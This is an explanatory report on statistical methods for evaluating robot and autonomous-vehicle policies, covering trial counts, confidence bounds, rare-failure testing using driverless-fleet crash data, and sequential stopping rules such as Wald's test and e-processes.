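The tester should report every trial that began. Suppose a 50-trial test has 44 successes, 3 failures and 3 voided trials that nobody repeated. The success rate is 94% if the voided trials are excluded and 88% if they count as failures. If the pass mark is between those two rates, whether the policy passes depends on how the voided trials are counted.

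Missing data matters most when it is concentrated in one policy's runs on one task. The Toyota study lost 104 simulated runs, only 0.2% of the total, for reasons such as failed uploads. But one policy was missing 15 of its 200 runs on a single task. Its success rate on that task could vary by 7.5 percentage points depending on how those runs ended.

### Independent trials and repeated positions

A complete set of trials can still contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose a tester runs 50 trials, ten from each of five starting positions. Some positions are easier than others, so two trials from the same position tend to have similar results. If n is the total number of trials, m the number from each position and ρ the correlation between trials from the same position, the equivalent number of independent trials is

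n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 14.

| Starting positions | Trials from each | Equivalent independent trials (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 25 | 2 | 38 |
| 10 | 5 | 23 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 |

With an observed success rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for 50 independent trials but 10.9 for the five-position test. Running more trials from the same five positions barely helps, because even thousands of them would be equivalent to no more than 5 / 0.3, or about 17, independent trials.

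The correlation can be much higher than 0.3, so 0.3 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting positions. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth, with overall success rates of 72% and 80%. The first policy's results imply a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.75, which means its 25 trials provide only as much information as six to eight independent ones. Five positions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

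This discount applies only when the claim extends beyond the tested positions. If a machine always presents parts in one of five fixed slots, and uses each equally often, testing those slots covers every position the policy will face. All 50 trials then count in full, provided nothing else links their results. The shirt-folding trials by Kress-Gazit and colleagues are likewise stronger evidence about their five starting positions than about other positions.

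Trials can also be related because they share an operator or a setup, or because the robot runs continuously, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), nobody resets the scene between jobs, so each job depends on the state left by earlier ones. The simplest solution is to treat the whole run as one observation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) did the same for objects, averaging each object's scores from five starting positions into one result. Statistical corrections for related trials are an alternative, but they can be unreliable when there are few runs.

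### Scoring safety and partial success

The policy with the highest success rate may not be the safest. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies that had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. The last column below averages four of the intermediate steps: picking up each spatula, flipping the pancake and lifting it.

| Policy | Full successes | Trials with a collision | Average of four steps |
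|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 (83%) | 0 of 18 | 96% |
| B | 11 of 17 (65%) | 2 of 17 | 91% |
| C | 4 of 23 (17%) | 0 of 23 | 80% |

Policy B succeeds far more often than C, but it is the only policy that collided, which it did twice. If the reward is 1 for a success, minus a penalty for a collision, B has the higher average reward when the penalty is below about 4, and C does when it is above that. A tester who chose the penalty after seeing these results could therefore put either policy ahead. The evidence that B is less safe than C is weak, because if they were equally likely to collide, there would still be a 17% chance that both collisions happened to B.

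A clearer approach is to set a separate limit on collisions and require the policy to meet both criteria. The tester can use the full error rate α for each criterion, because a policy that falls short on either one has a probability of at most α of passing that part of the test. If meeting any one of several criteria were enough, the tester would have to divide α among them.

Partial credit distinguishes a policy that nearly succeeds from one that does nothing. Barreiros and colleagues divided long tasks into yes-or-no milestones and scored each trial by the fraction completed. Setting a breakfast tray, for example, had 12 milestones, from opening a cabinet to adding a spoon. The difference between two types of policy was statistically significant on two of five long real-world tasks when measured by success rate, and on four when measured by milestone score. Partial credit can therefore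 reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies.

Milestones can also show where a policy fails. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on inserting a peg into a hole, and none succeeded in more than 3% of trials. One grasped the peg in 47% of trials and aligned it in 19%, while another grasped it in 39% but never aligned it.

A policy with a high milestone score may still not be ready for use. Pancake policy C completed 80% of the four steps but only 17% of the full tasks, because picking up a spatula earned as much credit as lifting the pancake. The tester should decide how much each milestone counts before the trials begin and record complete success separately. Each milestone should be necessary for success, or a policy that completes the task by an unexpected route may lose credit. Milestones should also be clear enough for two scorers to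 agree on.

Scoring errors also limit how precisely a test can measure success. In the Toyota study, a separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials. They disagreed with 2.31% of the original success scores and 6.25% of the answers to individual milestone questions. These rates are small compared with the uncertainty from running only 50 trials, which Barreiros and colleagues say gives an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide. But scoring errors matter when the pass mark is very high. If 2% of both successes and failures were mislabeled, a policy with a 99% success rate would appear to succeed only 97% of the time.

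### When the test departs from the plan

Mistakes during a test do not always make the data useless, but they narrow the claim it can support.

| Error | How it shows in the data | What claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy mid-test | More than one version number; often a jump in the success rate | Separate results for each version |
| Dropping bad trials | Gaps in trial numbers; exclusions concentrated in one policy or among failures | The result with every missing trial counted against the policy |
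| Drift in lighting or hardware | Success changes over time, including for a reference policy | Interleaved comparisons under the conditions that occurred; success rates for each period |
| Testing only easy conditions | Almost no failures; recorded conditions cover only part of the range | Performance under the tested conditions |

If a developer retrains a policy after 20 poor trials and then runs 30 more, the new version has 30 trials, not 50. It needs a new test with its own plan. Even a small correction can matter. After finishing their real trials, Barreiros and colleagues found that a coding error had scaled some training data incorrectly. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in simulation. The corrected model performed similarly under normal conditions and better under unfamiliar ones. The original results still describe the models tested, but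 they don't show the real success rate of a corrected model. They also don't show how much the success rate would vary if someone trained the same type of model again on the same data.

Drift can be much larger. After their lab was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies from four of its original starting positions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier trials from those positions but failed all eight new ones. If the success rate had not changed, a split this extreme would occur only about once in 500 times. The earlier result is still valid for the lab as it was before the reorganisation, but not for the lab as it is now. Alternating policies would have made a comparison between them fairer, but the old success rate still would not have applied to the new conditions.

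Easy conditions can hide large differences between policies. Xu and colleagues found that two policies succeeded 85% and 79% of the time under normal conditions in a simulated task that required toggling part of an object. Under severe lighting changes, one still succeeded 83% of the time, but the other fell to 11%. A test under normal lighting would support using either policy in that lighting, but wouldn't justify approving them for other conditions.

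The same limits apply if someone replaces a camera, changes the gripper or updates the software after a policy has passed. Repeating trials from a few of the original starting conditions can reveal a severe problem, as the eight shirt-folding trials did, but can easily miss a smaller one. If a policy's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the expected number of failures in eight trials rises only from 0.8 to 1.6.

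## How many trials a fixed-size test needs

In a fixed-size test, the tester sets the number of trials in advance and reads the result once, so the tester can calculate beforehand how many trials would be enough. The formulas assume that the trials are independent and sample the conditions in the test plan.

### Passing without a failure

The simplest rule passes a policy only if every trial succeeds. A policy exactly at the pass mark, where false approval is most likely, succeeds n times in a row with probability (pass mark)ⁿ. To keep the risk of false approval to at most α, the tester therefore needs

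(pass mark)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(pass mark), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(pass mark), rounded up.

For a pass mark of 95% and α = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the policy must succeed 59 times in a row. For high pass marks at the same α, n is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate at the mark, so a policy exactly at the mark would fail about three times on average in n trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of trials from 59 to 90.

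If the rule allows up to c failures, the chance that a policy at the pass mark p₀ gets through is

Σ C(n, i) · (1 − p₀)ⁱ · p₀ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to place i failures among n trials. The tester looks for the smallest n that brings this sum down to α.

| Pass mark (95% confidence) | No failures | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
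| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose a column before the first trial. Suppose the tester plans 59 trials but, after one failure, extends the test to 93 and passes the policy if there are no more failures. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 95% then passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the tester is also willing to extend to 124 trials after a second failure, it passes 9.3% of the time.

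Retraining after a failed test causes a similar problem. If a developer keeps adjusting a policy but its success rate stays at 95%, the policy has a 4.8% chance of passing each new 59-trial test and a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten. A developer who expects up to ten attempts can divide α by ten, which raises the requirement to 104 straight successes.

### The lower bound after the test

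After the trials, the same binomial sum gives a lower confidence bound on the success rate. This Clopper-Pearson bound (1934) is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have probability α. With 59 successes in 59 trials, the 95% bound is just above 95%. With one failure in 59 trials, it is 92.2%, and with two, it is 89.7%. Passing a policy when this bound reaches the pass mark is equivalent to the test in the table.

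The bound is slightly too cautious because successes come in whole numbers, which usually puts its error rate a little below α. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. Among all bounds with the same confidence level, this version underestimates the true success rate by the least on average.

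One experiment used a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. When objects that weren't red were added, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. A user who requires a success rate of at least 60% could therefore approve the policy for the first setting but not the second.

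The gain from the random number is small at this sample size. For 38 successes in 50, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound is about 64.0%, and the randomised bound can fall anywhere between that and about 66.2%. Two testers with identical results can therefore report different bounds. If the pass mark were 65%, one might approve the policy and the other reject it. The tester should draw the random number once and record it, because redrawing until the policy passes would invalidate the guarantee.

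Vincent and colleagues also calculate how far the bound falls below the true success rate on average. For 50 trials at 95% confidence, this average shortfall can be as large as 11.8 percentage points, depending on the true success rate. Their software takes any two of the confidence level, this maximum average shortfall and the number of trials, and computes the third.

### Choosing trials and allowed failures together

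With a pass mark of 95%, a policy that truly succeeds 98% of the time has only about a 30% chance (0.98⁵⁹) of completing 59 trials without a failure.

To choose a better rule, the tester needs a second success rate, high enough that rejecting a policy with that rate would be a serious mistake. The tester then starts with no allowed failures and finds the smallest n that meets the limit on false approvals. If the power at the second rate is too low, the tester allows one more failure and repeats the calculation. For a pass mark of 95% and α = 5%, this procedure gives the following rules.

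| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a 98% policy passes | Chance that a 99% policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% | 98% |
| 234 | 6 | 81% | 99% |

To get at least 80% power, a tester needs 124 trials if the policy's true rate is 99%, 234 if it is 98%, about 600 if it is 97%, and about 2,700 if it is 96%. The number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the pass mark.

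Checking whether the pass mark is higher than the job requires can therefore save many trials. A policy that succeeds 98% of the time needs 234 trials to have an 80% chance of passing a 95% mark. With a 90% mark, it would have about an 88% chance of passing a 61-trial test that allows two failures. If the true success rate is only a percentage point or so above the lowest acceptable rate, improving the policy may take less work than proving it good enough.

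### Measuring the success rate

A tester who needs the success rate itself, for example to budget for breakages, can start with Hoeffding's inequality. For n trials with scores between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that the observed average misses the true one by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 trials. It requires no guess about the success rate and also works for partial-credit scores. But it allows for the most variable scores possible, and even for those it gives more trials than necessary. When each trial is scored only as a success or failure, exact binomial intervals need about 400 trials for the same precision if the success rate is near 50%. If the rate is near 90%, about 160 trials give an interval 10 points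 wide, though it extends slightly further below the estimate than above it.

A tester can't rely on the figure of 160 trials without some evidence that the rate is near 90%. A pilot run can supply a guess. If the guess is wrong, the interval will be wider than planned, but its confidence level still holds as long as the tester keeps to the planned number of trials.

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for proving a high success rate. After 59 straight successes, it gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 84% on the success rate, while the exact calculation gives 95%. Hoeffding's bound would take 600 trials without a failure to reach 95%. It is weak here because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when a policy nearly always succeeds.

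### Telling two policies apart

For two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of trials per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided error rate of 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 350 trials per policy, or 700 in all. Comparing a single 70% policy with a known rate of 60% takes about 180 trials with the same error rate and power.

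| Success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 350 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |

Halving the gap between the first pair roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. The gap between 90% and 95% is also 5 points, but detecting it takes fewer trials because results vary less near 100%.

Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly use fewer than 50 trials per policy. With 50 trials each, a test has about an 18% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. That chance would reach 80% only if the better policy succeeded about 85% of the time and the other still succeeded 60% of the time. When a study of this size finds no significant difference, the policies may still differ by an amount that matters to the user.

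### Bounding every outcome at once

An average return can hide a small share of very bad trials. A tester can instead bound the whole distribution of returns, described by the function F(x), the probability that a trial's return is at most x. Vincent and colleagues compute an upper limit on this function:

F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε, for every x at once,

where Fₙ(x) is the share of the n observed trials with a return of at most x. A simple value for the margin comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality:

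ε = √(−ln(α) / (2n)).

At 95% confidence, ε is 0.173 for 50 trials and 0.387 for ten. The exact calculation that Vincent and colleagues use lowers the first value to about 0.170 and the second to 0.369.

Suppose a pouring robot's score is the share of ice that lands in the sink, and 3 of 50 trials score half or less. The tester can add 17 points to the observed 6% and say with 95% confidence that at most 23% of all trials would score that low. The 17-point margin holds for every threshold at once, so the tester can choose the threshold after seeing the results. One policy is better than another if a smaller share of its trials falls at or below every threshold. If each policy has the smaller share at some thresholds, the user has to decide which part of the range matters more.

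This flexibility makes the limit looser. If the tester had fixed the threshold at half the ice before the test, the exact binomial limit would have been about 15% instead of 23%. The difference is greatest for the worst outcomes. Even if all 50 trials score well, the limit on the whole distribution allows 17% of trials to score arbitrarily badly, whereas a binomial test of one threshold fixed in advance would allow 5.8%. A tester who already knows which outcome is unacceptable should test for that outcome directly.

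Vincent and colleagues checked their limits on five simulated tasks in which they changed the colours of objects or surroundings. For each task they built 100 limits from 40 trials each and compared them with 1,000 further runs. The limits on the whole distribution held in 91 to 97 of 100 cases, close to the intended 95. The observed distributions, with no margin added, were too optimistic about half the time.

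### Good is easier to prove than near-optimal

None of these sample sizes depends on how complicated the robot or its surroundings are. With 738 trials, a tester can estimate any policy's success rate to within 5 points, whether it moves one joint or thirty. Showing that no other policy would do much better is a different problem. A policy is ε-optimal if

V(policy) ≥ V* − ε,

where V is the expected return and V* is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve. Trials of one policy measure V(policy) but may reveal little about V*. If a robot always grasps a bottle from the left and succeeds 80% of the time, further trials of the same policy cannot show whether grasping from the right would succeed 95% of the time.

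Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) proved in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* that the same distinction applies to learning from logs. An offline algorithm can find a near-optimal policy if the logs cover what a good policy does, but it may be unable to verify that the policy is near-optimal. Verification needs broader coverage because the data must also rule out much better alternatives.

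They then asked how many real trials must supplement the logs. For every candidate policy, their condition compares how uncertain its return remains after combining the logs with the new trials to how far its return falls short of the best. A rough estimate is enough to rule out a policy that is far from optimal, but a policy within ε of the best needs an estimate accurate to about ε. The new trials should therefore explore relevant behaviour that the logs don't cover. Their algorithm collects close to the fewest trials that any algorithm would need to guarantee an ε-optimal policy.

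The proof covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features of each state and action. It does not directly give a trial count for a robot that works from camera images.

Most testers can avoid the problem. A factory needs a policy that meets its pass mark, whether or not a better one exists. If success is the only measure, a high enough success rate shows both that the policy meets the pass mark and that it is close to the best. After 59 straight successes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. If so, the policy is within 5 points of the best, since no policy can exceed 100%.

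### Rare failures

Suppose a factory will accept a robot arm only if it has a damaging collision in fewer than one cycle in 10,000. The zero-failure rule requires 29,956 trials without such a collision. At 30 seconds each, the trials take more than ten days of continuous running, and the arm fails the test if it has a single damaging collision.

Running this many trials is easier in simulation, where each trial takes few resources and collisions are harmless. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, use a zero-failure criterion to check neural controllers for a balancing pole and a quadrotor drone. If a controller violates a safety limit in any sampled scenarios, they add those scenarios to the training set and train again. A controller that passes has, at the chosen confidence level, at most the stated probability of a violation.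 The guarantee covers scenarios drawn from the simulated distribution, so it transfers to the real machine only as far as the simulation is accurate.

Road deaths are much rarer than one in 10,000 trials. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treated each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the zero-failure rule gives

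n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance, and the result would hold only if no one died. Kalra and Paddock then calculated how much driving would be needed to support more realistic claims.

| Claim about the death rate, at 95% confidence | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
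| No higher than the human rate, given no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Below the human rate, if truly 20% lower (50% power) | 5 billion | 225 |
| Below the human rate, if truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | about 500 |

The number of failures observed determines the precision of a measured failure rate. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, however common or rare they are. That means about 9,600 trials for a robot that fails in 1% of them, and 8.8 billion miles for cars with the same death rate per mile as human drivers.

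Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and called for other methods such as simulation and accelerated testing. A tester can also run risky conditions more often than they occur in use, then correct the results for the difference.

The 11 billion miles apply to a car that is only 20% safer than a human driver. If the car's true death rate were 80% lower than the human rate, about 580 million miles with at most two deaths would be enough for 80% power. If it were 90% lower, about 435 million miles with at most one death would be enough. The human rate also changes, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would shorten the zero-failure distance from 275 to 224 million miles.

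### What driverless fleets have shown

In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo published an analysis of its driverless trips through June, covering 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas. The closeness of this total to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation means little. Their rate covers deaths on all American roads, including freeways, while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets and compares them with human drivers in the same areas.

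Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Between the end of March and the end of June, it added about 51 million miles. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. This rate is based on about 183 crashes, enough to measure it to within roughly 15%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, but this is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves out cases whose police reports it has not obtained.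 If three of these were serious, the estimated reduction would fall to about 90%.

In three of the areas, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and its data shows a 100% reduction for each. The evidence varies in strength among the three.

| Area | Driverless miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate | Upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
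| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | below 0.01% | 30% of the human rate |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% | 84% of the human rate |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 158% of the human rate |

Austin has just passed the threshold of three expected failures, but Atlanta has not. On this evidence alone, Waymo's rate of serious crashes in Atlanta could still be higher than human drivers'.

The choice of which crashes to count can affect the result as much as chance. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) judged that only 22% of 736 crashes reported by several companies were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Waymo had 64 such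 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's figure. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

These results come from surface streets in cities with little snow, so they do not show how safe the cars are on freeways or in winter weather. They also come from cars Waymo had already put into service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what testing could prove before deployment.

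Most of the published results also pool the company's software versions, because, Waymo explains, splitting the miles would reduce statistical power. The results therefore describe the average of past versions and may not describe the newest one. To show that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, using only that version's miles, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. The fleet now covers that distance in about four weeks. But even if the new version had 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, it would have a 26% chance of having at least one in that distance and failing the zero-failure test.

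## Stopping a test of one policy early

A fixed-size test can waste many trials. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and the tester wants a false approval rate of at most 5% and at least a 90% chance of passing a policy that succeeds 98% of the time. The shortest fixed-size test that meets these requirements takes 76 trials and allows up to three failures. If a policy fails four of its first ten trials, it will fail the test whatever happens in the other 66. If a policy succeeds in all of its first 40 trials, the tester will also be tempted to stop. But approving policies early gives bad ones extra chances to pass, so the test needs a stopping rule that accounts for those chances.

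### Why repeated looks raise false approvals

The 5% limit of a fixed-size test holds only if the tester checks the result once. Suppose the tester recalculates the exact test after every trial and approves the policy the first time it passes. With a pass mark of 90%, the policy can pass after 29 trials with no failures, 46 with one, 61 with two, and so on. A policy that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has another chance to pass at each of these points.

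| Trials run | False approvals so far |
|---|---|
| 29 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 10.3% |
| 89 | 11.5% |

The error grows faster in tests that let the policy pass at any look. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the false positive rates for comparing two equally good treatments whose effects are normally distributed. Testing at the 5% level produces a false positive 8% of the time with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. With no limit on the number of looks, the rate reaches 100%, because the observed difference, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data accumulates and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

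People who check their results before deciding whether to collect more data rarely think of it as cheating. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes the lead researcher on a well-known study of "power posing", who later disavowed its conclusion. Her team ran about 25 subjects, checked the effect, then added 10, 7 and 5 more. "It seemed like saving money," she wrote. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

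Confidence bounds have the same weakness. *Physical AI* notes that the randomised lower bounds of Vincent and colleagues do not support optional stopping. A tester who watches such a bound and stops when it reaches the pass mark repeats the test in the table above.

### Stopping when the result is settled

Stopping early is safest when it cannot change the decision. In the 76-trial plan, the tester can reject the policy at its fourth failure and approve it at its 73rd success, since it could then have at most three failures in all 76 trials, which is within the limit. Statisticians call this curtailment. The false approval rate stays at 4.7% and the power at 93%, because every policy gets the same verdict as it would after all 76 trials.

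Curtailment saves far more trials on bad policies than on good ones. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time needs an average of 39 trials instead of 76, but one that succeeds 98% of the time still needs 73. The saving is largest for zero-failure tests, which end at the first failure. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time will fail a 59-trial test after five trials on average.

### Planned looks with an error budget

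To approve good policies sooner, the tester can schedule a few looks at the results in advance and divide the 5% among them. Medical statisticians call this a group-sequential design. Suppose the tester first looks after 38 trials and approves the policy only if it has not failed. A policy with a 90% success rate has a 0.9³⁸, or 1.8%, chance of passing, which leaves 3.2% for the second look. If the tester otherwise continues to 79 trials and again allows up to three failures in total, the second look adds 3.1%, for a total of 4.9%.

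The power is still 93%, and a 98% policy has a 46% chance of passing at the first look. If the tester also stops as soon as the result is settled, the test averages 58 trials for a 98% policy and 39 for a 90% policy. In exchange, the longest possible test rises from 76 trials to 79.

The allowed false-positive rate can be divided among the looks in different ways. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look, while the O'Brien-Fleming design requires much stronger evidence at early looks. For a single look halfway through a two-sided test at the 5% level, it requires a difference of about 2.78 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The final threshold can then stay close to 1.96, so a test that runs to the end loses little power.

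A tester who doesn't want to calculate the overlap between looks can give each look a fixed share of the budget. With five looks at 1% each, the total can't exceed 5%. This is stricter than necessary, because a policy that is lucky at one look is often lucky at the next, and adding the shares counts that luck twice. At a pass mark of 90%, a 1% limit requires 44 straight successes, compared with 29 for a 5% limit.

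### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test that can stop after any trial. It compares how well two specific success rates explain the results. For a pass mark of 90% and a good policy's rate of 98%, the likelihood ratio after s successes and f failures is

Λ = (0.98 / 0.90)ˢ × (0.02 / 0.10)ᶠ.

Each success multiplies Λ by 1.089 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. With α and β again as the tolerated rates of false approval and false rejection, Wald's thresholds are

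- approve if Λ ≥ (1 − β) / α,
- reject if Λ ≤ β / (1 − α),

and the tester runs another trial while Λ lies between them. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the thresholds are 18 and about 0.105. The policy passes after 34 straight successes, since 1.089³⁴ is just over 18. One failure cancels about 19 successes, because 1.089¹⁹ is about 5.

| Failures so far | Approve at trial | Reject if the latest failure came by trial |
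|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | – |
| 1 | 54 | – |
| 2 | 74 | 13 |
| 3 | 94 | 33 |
| 4 | 114 | 53 |

Wald also derived an approximation for the average length. It divides the expected value of ln Λ at the end of the test by its expected change per trial. For a 98% policy, the expected change per trial is

0.98 × ln(1.089) + 0.02 × ln(0.2) ≈ 0.051,

and the expected final value is 0.9 × ln(18) + 0.1 × ln(0.105) ≈ 2.38. Dividing the second by the first gives about 46 trials. The same calculation for a 90% policy gives 24.

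These figures are slightly too low because they assume that Λ lands exactly on a threshold, when in practice it overshoots. For example, two failures at the start take Λ to 0.04, far below the lower threshold of 0.105. An exact count gives average lengths of 50 and 30 trials, a false approval rate of 5.2% and a power of 94%.

| Plan | False approval at 90% | Power at 98% | Average trials, 98% policy | Average trials, 90% policy |
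|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 76 trials | 4.7% | 93% | 76 | 76 |
| Fixed, stopped when settled | 4.7% | 93% | 73 | 39 |
| Two looks, stopped when settled | 4.9% | 93% | 58 | 39 |
| Wald's test | 5.2% | 94% | 50 | 30 |

Wald's test therefore saves about a third of the trials on a good policy and three fifths on a bad one. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, at these two success rates, no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer trials on average. But the result depends on the thresholds used. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's threshold formulas guarantee only that the two error rates add up to at most α + β, not that each stays within its own limit. Some software packages use the formulas anyway.

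Fischer and Ramdas describe thresholds that do guarantee both limits, 1/α for approval and β for rejection. In the example these are 20 and 0.10, which moves the first possible approval from 34 successes to 36. The exact false approval rate falls to about 4.4%, and the power stays at 94%. They also propose enlarging each step of the evidence just enough to use up the margin lost to overshoot. This version never stops later than the test that uses the 1/α and β thresholds alone. In simulations with normally distributed data and no rejection threshold, it needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations. The gain is usually smaller for success-or-failure data, where a success moves Λ only a little past the approval threshold.

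Wald's test has no maximum length. For a policy that succeeds 98% of the time, about one test in ten is still undecided after 76 trials, when the fixed-size test would be over. Tests take longest when the policy's success rate is between the two chosen rates. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time needs roughly 60 trials on average and passes about half the time.

The tester can solve this by stopping at trial 94 and rejecting any policy still undecided, which gives a false approval rate of 4.9% and power just under 90%. Rejecting undecided policies can only lower the false approval rate, so the tester can safely add a cap without a new calculation. Approving undecided policies that "look good" at the cap could raise the rate.

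### Evidence that stays valid whenever the test stops

A test may also end early or be extended for reasons its stopping rule didn't anticipate. The robot may break, the lab booking may end, or a manager may pay for 20 more trials because the first 50 looked promising. An e-process keeps its error guarantee in all these cases. It is a running score that starts at 1 and, if the policy does not exceed the pass mark, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops.

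The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bettor who starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes money against the claim that the policy's success rate is no more than 90%. The bettor's money grows by a factor of 1.089 after a success and shrinks to a fifth after a failure. If the rate is exactly 90%, the bet is fair:

0.90 × (0.98 / 0.90) + 0.10 × (0.02 / 0.10) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.

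If the rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the policy is better than 90%. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a gain can occur by luck. If E is the score after each trial and the policy does not exceed the mark, then

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The error guarantee holds however many times the tester checks E, so the tester can monitor it continuously. For α = 5%, the tester can approve the policy as soon as E reaches 20.

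This flexibility costs some trials. The e-process needs 36 straight successes, while a fixed zero-failure test needs 29.

| Failures | Fixed-size test, limit chosen in advance | Wald's test | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 trials | 34 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 74 | 75 |
| 3 | 76 | 94 | 95 |

A tester with a fixed-size plan has to choose one row before the first trial. With the e-process, the tester can use all the rows in the same test, so a policy that fails on trial 10 can still pass the test at trial 56.

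The fixed zero-failure test is equivalent to staking everything on success in every trial, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". Each success multiplies the bettor's money by 1/0.90, so it passes 20 times the starting amount after 29 straight successes, but a single failure loses all of it. Staking less on each trial requires the seven extra successes but lets the bettor recover from a failure.

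The bet also has to suit the policy. A bettor who expects a 98% success rate makes money over time only if the true rate exceeds about 95%. Against a 93% policy, that bettor tends to lose money, even though the policy is above the 90% threshold. A tester who doesn't know what rate to expect can spread the initial dollar evenly over bets on every rate from 90% to 100%. This mixture will eventually pass any policy above 90%, but a policy with no failures needs 43 trials to pass instead of 36. The tester can also adjust each bet to the results of earlier trials. Either way, the tester must place each bet before seeing the trial's outcome.

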